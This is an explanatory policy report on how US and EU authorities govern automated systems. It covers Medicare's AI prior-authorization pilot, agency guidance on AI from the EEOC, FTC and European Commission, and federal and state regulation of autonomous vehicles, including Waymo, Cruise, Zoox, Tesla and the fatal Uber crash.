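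CMS created the program through a Federal Register notice on July 1, 2025, six months before it began. The notice announced the program instead of proposing it. The agency relied on a law that lets it test new ways of paying for care and waive some requirements during the tests. Earlier in 2025 its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), had withdrawn a longstanding policy of generally using notice and comment for benefit rules even where federal law did not require it. Doctors' and hospitals' associations wrote to CMS anyway. The American Medical Association warned that paying companies based on denials would lead them to refuse needed care.

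HHS considered the notice to be guidance, so it did not formally submit it to Congress, as agencies must with new rules. Four Democratic senators asked GAO, Congress's audit office, for a ruling. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), issued in May, GAO concluded that the notice was a rule. Doctors in the six states could not avoid the new process, and the contractors that normally process Medicare claims had to follow the private companies' decisions. HHS had argued that the coverage standards were unchanged, but GAO answered that changing who reviews a claim, with what tools and for what pay, could change the outcome.

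The ruling did not stop the program, but it helped Wyden bring a resolution to repeal it. On July 16 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up the resolution. Idaho Republican Mike Crapo defended WISeR by pointing to skin substitutes, products used on chronic wounds. Medicare's spending on them rose from $256 million in 2019 to $10 billion in 2024. Wyden answered that Medicare had since cut the price it paid, and that skin substitutes made up less than 1% of the services under review in Washington State.

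A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would ban funding for the program. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to block the funding. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

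The best evidence so far on the pilot's results is a JAMA study, described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Researchers used health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country from 2024 through June 2026. Patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary, so either side in the Senate could cite the figures.

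Records from EFF's lawsuit are clearer about the launch. CMS wanted answers within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in February. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. A month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it had not finished testing its software and would approve every request until the software was ready.

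CMS noticed many of these problems. Between January and March it sent warnings to four of the six contractors and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer. The public saw those letters only in October, after EFF sued for them.

### The case for formulas

Agencies defend these systems by arguing that a consistent formula can replace arbitrary human judgment. Under Arkansas's old method, one nurse might have given a person 40 hours and another 56 for the same needs. Supporters of WISeR likewise hope that AI can catch overuse faster and more consistently than manual review. Anyone can check a published formula, unlike a nurse's private judgment, and the agency can correct the formula for everyone at once.

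Idaho offers the most direct test, because people there could once ask a human to reconsider the budget set by the software. Reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, and the state then abolished this form of review. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask, so 62% is not the error rate for the whole program, but it does suggest that the formula missed needs that a person could see.

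Idaho's formula also relied on human judgment. An assessor had to choose between "assistance" and "total support", and copy scores by hand from 13 pages onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. In Arkansas, the answer about the amputated foot fit the question but was useless as a description of the person. The formulas removed the chance for someone who had met the claimant to notice that the total made no sense.

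Michigan's figures give the agencies some support. Findings that involved staff had a 44% error rate, which is still very bad but about half the rate for findings the software made alone. The two sets of cases may have differed, and staff who begin with an accusation from a computer are not judging independently. Human review has made a large difference in Texas, where contractors approved 62% of WISeR requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The physicians approved more than half of the requests that had not passed at first. The national approval rate in Medicare Advantage is 92%, according to figures relayed by the AASM, a sleep medicine association. But CMS chose the WISeR procedures because it suspected overuse, so a lower rate there does not by itself indicate error.

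Robodebt was the most consistent of these systems because it used the same arithmetic for everyone. Its results were roughly right for people with steady earnings but wrong for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits. The error affected people throughout the program, whereas a caseworker's bad guess would have harmed only the people on one caseload.

The defense is therefore strongest where an agency publishes its formula, tests it on real cases and lets people challenge the result. None of the five older systems met all three conditions, though using software does not prevent an agency from meeting them. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues treat testing as a requirement of fair procedure. They also describe understaffed agencies that are now trying AI, including one that claims its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. Colorado's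 errors came to light partly because someone could compare the code with the written rules line by line, which may not be possible with a system that learned its rules from examples.

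## Agency guidance

The US health department considered the notice that launched its Medicare reviews guidance, but GAO concluded that it was a rule. Such disputes are common because the label determines how much procedure an agency owes the public. The law professor Ronald Levin writes in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption* that the guidance exemption may be the most frequently litigated issue of rulemaking procedure in the federal courts.

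### Rules, interpretations and policy statements

An agency uses a legislative rule to create a new legal duty under a power Congress has given it. Such a rule generally needs notice and comment, and the agency can penalize firms that break it. An agency uses an interpretive rule to explain what it thinks an existing law means, and a policy statement to announce how it plans to use its discretion. Section 553(b) exempts both from notice and comment, though agencies must still publish them.

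Suppose a consumer agency is worried about chatbots that steer shoppers toward a sponsor's products. It could write a legislative rule requiring a label on sponsored answers, and a company that omitted the label would be breaking the law. It could instead publish its view that an unlabeled sponsored answer is "deceptive" under an old statute, or announce that its lawyers will give such cases priority. With either form of guidance, the agency would still have to convince a judge that the company had broken the statute. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

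Agencies and courts do not always agree on which guidance is binding. In testimony to a House committee, Yale law professor Parrillo (2018) said there was consensus that policy statements do not bind, but confusion among judges and officials about interpretive rules. Nobody knows exactly how many guidance documents exist, but they far outnumber regulations and statutes, according to Nabavi Noori (2022).

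### Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

A company may follow agency guidance that it thinks misreads the law because going to court would cost more. For example, a company might put its chance of winning at 70%. If following the guidance would cost $200,000, and fighting it would cost $1 million in legal fees plus a 30% chance of a $5 million penalty, for an expected total of $2.5 million, the company will probably comply, in which case no judge will consider whether the agency was right.

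The best evidence on how often firms reason like this comes from Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, which drew on 135 interviews with people in agencies, industry and nonprofit groups to test the complaint that guidance binds in practice. Firms felt the most pressure to comply when they needed the agency's approval before selling a product, or when the same officials would judge them repeatedly and they wanted those officials' goodwill. Compliance staff inside firms also tended to favor following guidance. Firms that rarely dealt with the agency and faced only a small chance of an enforcement case had more freedom to ignore guidance.

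Parrillo also found that officials often stick to guidance they are free to depart from because they are trying to be fair. If an official makes an exception for one firm, its competitors may complain of favoritism, and firms that relied on the published approach may feel cheated. Reviewing requests for exceptions also takes staff time, which many agencies lack. An agency can therefore end up treating guidance as binding even if no one planned to avoid rulemaking. Parrillo did not interview a random sample, so the study is better evidence of why this happens than of how often it does.

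### Do agencies choose guidance to avoid scrutiny?

In 2000 the law professor Todd Rakoff observed that agencies seemed to be using guidance more. Other scholars later speculated that this was partly a response to rulemaking becoming more burdensome, according to the law review site Jotwell. *Strategic or Sincere?* (Raso 2010) was the first large-scale test of this suspicion. It found that agency leaders did not issue guidance strategically, use it to carry out ideological policies, or produce it in large quantities.

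Critics still point to the volume of guidance. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* counts more than 73,000 federal guidance items in fall 2020 and almost 110,000 by summer 2022. The foundation, which litigates against government regulation, links the increase to a 2021 order by President Biden that lifted restrictions on guidance. But the count gives a routine form letter the same weight as a document that changes an industry, and it does not show why officials chose guidance.

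Raso's and Parrillo's findings make it hard to argue that agencies generally abuse guidance. But the findings concern agencies' ordinary work, and they don't rule out a president deliberately choosing guidance for a contested policy. Both studies also predate the government's main documents on AI.

### The employment agency's AI documents

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. In May 2022 it published advice on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. A year later it published a document on Title VII, which bars discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Law360, a legal news service, reported that the 2023 document covered resume scanners, chatbots, employee monitoring software and AI-scored tests.

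In one of the document's examples, an algorithm scores a personality test taken by 80 White and 40 Black applicants. If 48 White and 12 Black applicants advance, the selection rates are 60% and 30%. The Black applicants' rate is half the White applicants' rate, below the four-fifths that regulators use as a rough warning sign. The EEOC said an employer could be responsible for such a result even if an outside supplier built the test. An employer without a specialist lawyer could have used this example to check its own software.

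The documents created no new duties. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, told TechTarget that they were meant to help employers understand how existing law would apply to AI. They could still be useful in court. In April 2024 the EEOC cited its AI guidance in a brief supporting Derek Mobley, who had sued the software company Workday after more than 100 rejected job applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher*.

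In January 2025 President Trump made commissioner Andrea Lucas acting chair of the EEOC, which then took both documents off its website, as Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) records. National Law Review found one surviving page on AI and disability, with a video and links that no longer worked. The EEOC did not ask for public comment before removing the documents and had no legal duty to. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an agency that can issue an interpretation without notice and comment can also change it the same way.

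Removing the advice did not change the law or employers' liability. It mainly hurt people who could not afford to find out what the law required, including rejected applicants who did not know they could challenge a software score.

The EEOC's 2024 guidance on workplace harassment took longer to undo. The commission had adopted it by vote and rescinded it by vote in 2026, after a Texas court struck down the parts that protected transgender employees, according to ArentFox Schiff's *EEOC Votes to Revoke 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace*. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair whom the White House removed in January 2025, told ABA Journal that she objected to the commission again acting without notice or comment.

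### The 2025 order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks to limit state regulation of AI. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order does not override state laws, because a president cannot repeal them by executive order. The order directs federal agencies to use powers they already had.

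The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had 90 days to publish a policy statement explaining when federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would supersede conflicting state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

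Issuing a policy statement saved time. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, estimates that the FTC needs about seven years to complete a full trade regulation rule. But a policy statement can only explain the FTC's view that the existing statute already overrides state law. It cannot create new power to do so.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

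The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) noted that it came hours before the July 4 holiday weekend. The FTC argues that companies advertise their AI systems as trying to give the best and most accurate answer, so a company that secretly trains its system to pursue an ideological aim deceives its customers, which the FTC Act forbids. It concludes that federal law overrides a state law that pushes a company into such deception, because the state law conflicts with the Act.

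Ordinary mistakes by a model would not count. A company could also pursue other aims if it disclosed them prominently, though Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that a line in the terms of service might not be enough. The firm expects companies to complain that the FTC has not defined "accuracy" or "ideological objectives", and to argue that decisions about a model's output are protected speech.

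The FTC's main target is Colorado, whose AI law aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems. The FTC fears that developers will distort accurate answers to avoid liability for results that differ between groups. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that one group will default more often. A developer worried about a state lawsuit might quietly adjust the scores while still advertising the model as the most accurate available. The FTC would then have a plausible deception case. But the state could reply that telling customers about the adjustment would be enough to remove the conflict between federal and state law.

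Commenters from different camps found the preemption argument weak. The International Center for Law & Economics, which often opposes regulation, told the FTC that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. The privacy group EPIC said that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws.

These groups could object because the FTC had invited comments until July 31, though the law did not require it to. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, calls the invitation a "curious step" for a policy statement. The Federal Register's record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed only 40 comments five days before the deadline. The commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

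No court had ruled on the FTC's theory when the commission proposed it. The Colorado litigation is about a different question, whether the state's original law is constitutional. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block that law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. A federal court then barred the state from enforcing the law, or any amended version, until Colorado had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). In May the legislature replaced the law with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the FTC thinks it raises many of the same concerns.

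### Broadband money as a condition

The threat to withhold broadband money could matter more to states than the FTC's opinion. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program to connect places with poor internet service. About $20 billion was on hold in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The December order told the Commerce Department to deny, as far as federal law allows, states with "onerous" AI laws the money left after they paid for building networks.

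In September 2026 the administration let states spend some of the leftover BEAD money on new construction projects. It put off guidance on other uses, which senators from both parties were still requesting at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). A legislator considering an AI bill therefore had to guess how much money it might cost the state, and that may discourage legislation as effectively as a written penalty would.

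A funding condition has more force than a policy statement because a state has to accept it to get the money. It also faces firmer legal limits, since the conditions Congress attaches to grants must relate to the program's purpose and cannot be coercive. To establish that relationship, the order tells officials to describe how a patchwork of state AI laws undermines broadband networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* reports. The connection is weak because a law on AI in hiring, for example, has little to do with laying cable.

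Calling the condition a "policy notice" may not exempt it from procedural requirements either. In December 2025 GAO found that an earlier broadband policy notice had made substantive changes to the rights and obligations of states and grant applicants, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule* (2025). In the closest court ruling, from June 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the Agriculture Department from tying its grants to the administration's policies on diversity and immigration (NTD's *Judge Blocks USDA From Tying Federal Funds to Trump Admin Policies*). States challenging an AI condition would probably make similar arguments.

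### The EU's guidelines and code of practice

The European Commission also relies on guidance to apply the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, but legislators planned for much of that guidance. The Act requires guidelines on the practices it bans and provides for a code of practice for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks.

| Document | Who could take part | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
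| EEOC's AI documents (2022 and 2023) | No formal comment period | None of their own; withdrawn in 2025 |
| FTC's proposed statement (July 2026) | Anyone, for about a month | None of its own |
| EU guidelines on banned practices (February 2025) | Anyone, for four weeks in late 2024 | Not binding on firms or courts |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models (July 2025) | Anyone, for a month in spring 2025 | Not binding on firms or courts |
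| EU code of practice (July 2025) | About 1,000 participants who had signed up | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show compliance |

The Commission made important choices in both sets of guidelines. For example, the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces. The Commission interprets this to mean that a call center may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices but may use it on its customers.

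The Act's binding articles also set no minimum size for a general-purpose model, although its introductory recitals mention a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Commission chose an indicative threshold of 10^23 computing operations in training, for models that can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. No parliament voted on these two thresholds, which leave many firms with no duties under this part of the Act.

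Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice and published three drafts for comment. Companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups took part. Participation was much broader than for any of the US documents, though campaigners complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters.

The first draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess six risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final code makes four compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Developers may still have to consider discrimination under a more general duty to look for other risks, but they have more say in whether it qualifies.

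Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission has warned that it may ask non-signatories for more information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code gives signatories less protection than a harmonized standard would, because it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

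### Speed, participation and the courts

Guidance is most useful when a law is vague and people need an answer soon. Without the Commission's guidelines, each call center would have had to pay for its own legal opinion on emotion recognition. The Commission can also raise its 10^23 threshold as computing gets cheaper, while an amendment to the Act would need agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. But officials do not always issue guidance quickly, even though speed is the justification for skipping the longer procedure. The Commission published its guidelines on banned practices two days after the bans took effect, and the FTC missed its deadline.

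How easily guidance can be corrected depends on who wants the change. A new EEOC chair could withdraw the agency's advice in days, but rejected job applicants had no comparable way to get it reinstated.

Judicial review of guidance is weak in both the US and the EU. US courts often decline to hear a challenge to guidance until the agency has taken some action with legal consequences, and firms that comply out of caution never face such action. Judges do sometimes strike guidance down, as in the Texas ruling on harassment. In the EU, the Court of Justice refused in 2018 to consider Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding. European firms do have one protection, because the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without good reason.

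Inviting comments before issuing important guidance would address part of the problem. Many US agencies already did so voluntarily in 1976, when ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended the practice. But it can delay final guidance. The Food and Drug Administration takes comments on much of its guidance, and some of its drafts have stayed drafts for years while companies followed them anyway.

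## Autonomous vehicles

People in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix can hail a car with nobody at the wheel. Congress has never passed a law dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, which can drive themselves in some or all conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicle design, while the states license drivers and write traffic rules. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not driving skill, because the states were already testing human drivers. A company could therefore put driving software on the road in any state that didn't forbid it.

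Manufacturers also certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. It tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order a recall.

### The stalled bills

In 2017 Congress seemed close to passing a federal law on autonomous vehicles. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, sponsored by Ohio Republican Bob Latta, by voice vote, according to National Law Review. The bill would have barred states from placing "unreasonable restrictions" on autonomous vehicles and let companies sell many more that did not meet federal standards. In October a Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, also by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Commerce Approves AV START Act, Other bills and nominations*).

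AV START's sponsor, John Thune, then tried the Senate's nearest equivalent to a consent agenda, a "hotline", in which party leaders ask every senator's office whether anyone objects to passing a bill without debate or a recorded vote. One Republican and several Democrats objected, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018*. A council usually votes the same evening on an item pulled from its consent agenda, but a Senate bill that loses unanimous consent may need days of floor time, and AV START never got any.

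The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the House and Senate autonomous vehicle bills died. In March 2018, five Democratic senators, led by Dianne Feinstein of California, published their objections to the Senate bill, including that it would override state law. Trial lawyers opposed clauses that could push injured passengers into private arbitration, and cycling groups wanted more protection for people outside the car. The sponsors rewrote the bill in December, and some senators considered attaching it to a spending bill. Jan Schakowsky, a lead sponsor of the House bill, opposed trying to "rush it through" that way. The Senate passed a spending bill without it.

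The objectors had stopped a weak federal law from passing quietly. But without a law, NHTSA and the states made the decisions, many of which got even less attention.

Latta's latest version, introduced in February 2026, would override state and local bans on vehicles whose makers have prepared a safety case, a documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough. A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11. Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had sponsored it with Latta, withdrew her support and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft would allow commercial deployment "without any notice to the public".

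Legislation on driverless trucks got further. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a $580 billion highway bill that includes the first federal framework for them. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62–2 in May 2026, but despite the paper's title, the full House had not yet voted. Few members would reject a five-year highway program over its section on driverless trucks, just as Fresno's council was unlikely to reject a $23.7 million grant over plate readers. In the Senate, Ted Cruz wants to put autonomous vehicle rules in the highway bill, while Maria Cantwell wants to handle them separately.

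Congress could not agree on how to pay for the highway program, so it extended the current law until December 11, 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

### The 2016 letter to Google

The first major federal decision on driverless cars was a letter NHTSA sent to Google on February 4, 2016. Google had asked the agency in November 2015 how the safety standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal rules define the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's car would have no such occupant. NHTSA (2016) replied that the driver was the car's software, reasoning that if no occupant can drive, it makes more sense to treat "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving" as the driver.

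This did not solve Google's problem, because the brake standard requires a foot control, which software cannot press. Google asked NHTSA to treat the requirement as inapplicable. The agency answered that an interpretation cannot change the plain words of a standard, however sensible the result, so Google would need a new rule or a temporary exemption. Other standards require controls that the driver can operate. NHTSA accepted that the software could count as the driver under these standards too, but it had no test for whether software could "operate" a control, so it could not conclude that the car complied.

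Only Google and the agency took part. The press learned of the letter when it appeared on NHTSA's website the following week (Fortune, 2016). Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant, and IndustryWeek described it as "a green light of sorts". But it had little effect on the road, because Google's project became Waymo, which put its software in ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals and so needed no exemption (Quartz, 2026).

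NHTSA took ten years to act on the brake pedal requirement. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*), this time using notice and comment.

### Voluntary guidance

In September 2016 NHTSA asked developers to send it a safety assessment covering 15 subjects, including cybersecurity, privacy and how a vehicle behaves after a crash. A year later the Trump administration replaced this policy with a shorter one that covered 12 and left out privacy, ethics and vehicle registration. Both were voluntary guidance, and NHTSA took comments on each only after publishing it.

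The guidance had little visible effect in practice. By late 2019 only 16 developers had published an assessment, although more than 60 had permits to test in California. That year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory, but NHTSA did not. In July 2026 NHTSA began its first update of the technical guidance since 2017 and invited comments. New subjects in the update include emergency responders and remote assistance, in which a human helps a stuck vehicle from a distance (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

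### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA began requiring crash reports in June 2021, when it served an order on 108 companies (Inside Global Tech, 2021). They had to report serious crashes within a day if an automated system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. They reported less serious crashes involving fully automated systems monthly. The order also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which still need a person's attention.

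NHTSA issued the order under its power to investigate defects, so it did not have to go through notice and comment. The public could comment later on the paperwork burden, as federal law requires for information collections. The order gave outsiders their first national record of these crashes, and because it was binding, the agency could penalize companies that filed incomplete reports.

In late 2024 Reuters reported that one of Donald Trump's transition teams had recommended scrapping the program. The new administration instead relaxed it in April 2025, again without asking for comments first. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025) and no longer have to report some other crashes. Consumer Reports (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but said the changes did not meaningfully address underreporting.

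A bigger weakness is that the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Fifty crashes would be a terrible record over one million miles but probably a very good one over 100 million. NHTSA has considered replacing the order with a formal rule that might require companies to report mileage and fleet size (Mondaq).

### Exemptions, and Tesla's way around them

A manufacturer whose vehicle cannot meet a standard can ask for an exemption. The exemption for commercial use covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and NHTSA must publish the request, take comments and explain its decision. NHTSA does not seek comments on decisions under a separate program for research and demonstrations.

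Zoox, an Amazon company, has used both self-certification and an exemption for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigated whether it did. In August 2025 the agency ended the dispute with a demonstration exemption, which covered all of the company's robotaxis on public roads (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox could give free rides but not charge for them.

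In March 2026 NHTSA opened Zoox's commercial exemption request to comments until April 10. The US Chamber of Commerce supported it, arguing that America risked falling behind China (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*). On July 31 the agency exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards for two years. It kept some control by requiring the company to get authorizations for its operations, which NHTSA can expand as the technology matures.

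The decision also showed the limits of the comment process. NHTSA wrote that no federal performance requirements exist for software that replaces a human driver, and that it could not demand a higher level of safety from such software when deciding on an exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The agency could ask whether the robotaxi stopped as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, but it thought it had little power to consider comments arguing that the software drove poorly. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety told Axios that there was "a finger on the scale toward the mass deployment of autonomous vehicles".

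On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few of its two-seat Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla did not ask for an exemption and told NHTSA that the cars met every applicable federal standard. The agency opened an inquiry the day service began, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to find out how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA had refused to accept that argument from Google for the brake pedal, although the 2016 letter applied only to Google's design.

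Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA, but the public version of its response contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Anyone could read and comment on Zoox's application before paid service began, whereas Tesla's customers can ride in a Cybercab without being able to find out why the company thinks it is legal.

The advantage of self-certification may soon matter less, because NHTSA is rewriting the standards. In October it proposed equipment rules for vehicles without manual controls, including cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). These proposals go through notice and comment, but they mostly concern hardware. For driving ability, the agency is paying $5 million for a three-year project with an affiliate of SAE, the engineers' standards body, to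 gather data for the first performance standards. It also plans a rulemaking that would ask the public how to test automated driving systems. Thousands of driverless vehicles will be on the road while this work continues.

### San Francisco's vote and Waymo's advice letter

California regulates robotaxis more closely than the federal government does. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Cities have almost no say in either decision.

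The CPUC handles many requests through advice letters, in which a regulated company asks for something within terms that the commission has already set. Anyone can protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds, and protesters cannot reopen a policy that the commission has already decided. The commissioners must vote in public on letters classed as Tier 3. For Tier 2 letters, the staff decide whether the request complies with existing rules. If they don't suspend the letter for further review, it can take effect after 30 days.

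In November 2020 the commission set up a permit system for driverless passenger services. A company's first permit required a Tier 3 letter, while later changes to its passenger safety plan could be made through a Tier 2 letter. This technical distinction later determined whether commissioners or staff would decide on Waymo's move into Los Angeles.

| | August 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Cruise and Waymo: paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour | Waymo: paid driverless rides in Los Angeles and on the San Francisco Peninsula, including freeways |
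| Who decided | Commissioners, 3–1 | Staff, by letter |
| How people objected | Written protests and more than six hours of public testimony | Written protests |
| Main objectors | City transport agencies, the fire department, taxi drivers | San Mateo County, South San Francisco, Los Angeles's transport department, taxi drivers |
| What followed | Cruise lost its permits within three months; Waymo kept growing | Waymo opened to the public in Los Angeles in November 2024 |

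The 2023 hearing had most of the features of good public deliberation. The commission had postponed the vote twice. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, reported more than 50 cases of driverless cars interfering with firefighters that year. Disabled riders spoke on both sides, and some described drivers who had refused to carry their guide dogs. Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner who voted no, wanted more information about the problems with emergency crews before deciding. John Reynolds, one of the three who voted yes, had worked as a lawyer for Cruise.

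A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging at first. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and the company stopped operating nationwide. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of reports required by the crash-reporting order. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

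People at the hearing had therefore identified a real problem but had not changed the decision. The DMV did more to protect the public without a hearing, once it had evidence of what had gone wrong.

Waymo filed its Tier 2 letter in January 2024. In February staff suspended it for up to 120 days for further review, which local officials hoped would give them time to negotiate. Staff approved the expansion on March 1, without a vote by the commissioners. San Mateo County wanted a say over where and how the cars would operate, but staff had to judge whether Waymo's safety plan met the 2020 rules, which gave local governments no veto.

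The commission had adopted the permit system after an open proceeding, and the letter and the protests were public, so staff did not make this policy in secret. But in 2020 residents of Los Angeles had little reason to follow a proceeding about a service that did not exist there. By the time they did, the procedure no longer allowed the question that mattered most to them, whether the service should come at all.

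The objections have since moved to legislatures. California passed a law in 2024 that lets police, starting in July 2026, issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Police previously had no driver to ticket. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV. San Francisco also had traffic jams involving Waymo cars on July 4, 2026, after earlier failures during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). That month Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national procedures for robotaxis at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). The bill covers the problem the fire chief had raised three years earlier. City leaders supported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced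 by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### Arizona's executive order

Arizona opened its roads to self-driving vehicle tests by executive order, without a bill, a rule or a hearing. Governor Doug Ducey signed the order in August 2015. It told state agencies to support the testing and set up an oversight committee whose members he chose. Companies that kept a person in the vehicle did not need a special permit or have to report how their tests were going.

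Uber began testing around Phoenix in August 2016. The public learned this only in March 2018, when The Guardian published emails between the company and Ducey's office. The governor's staff denied that any testing had been secret, since the executive order was public. Residents could have read that testing was legal without learning that Uber was testing on their streets.

In December 2016 California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them. California's stricter rule protected San Francisco partly by moving the risk to Arizona.

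On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, and had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. It was relying on the operator to act, but the operator was looking at a phone.

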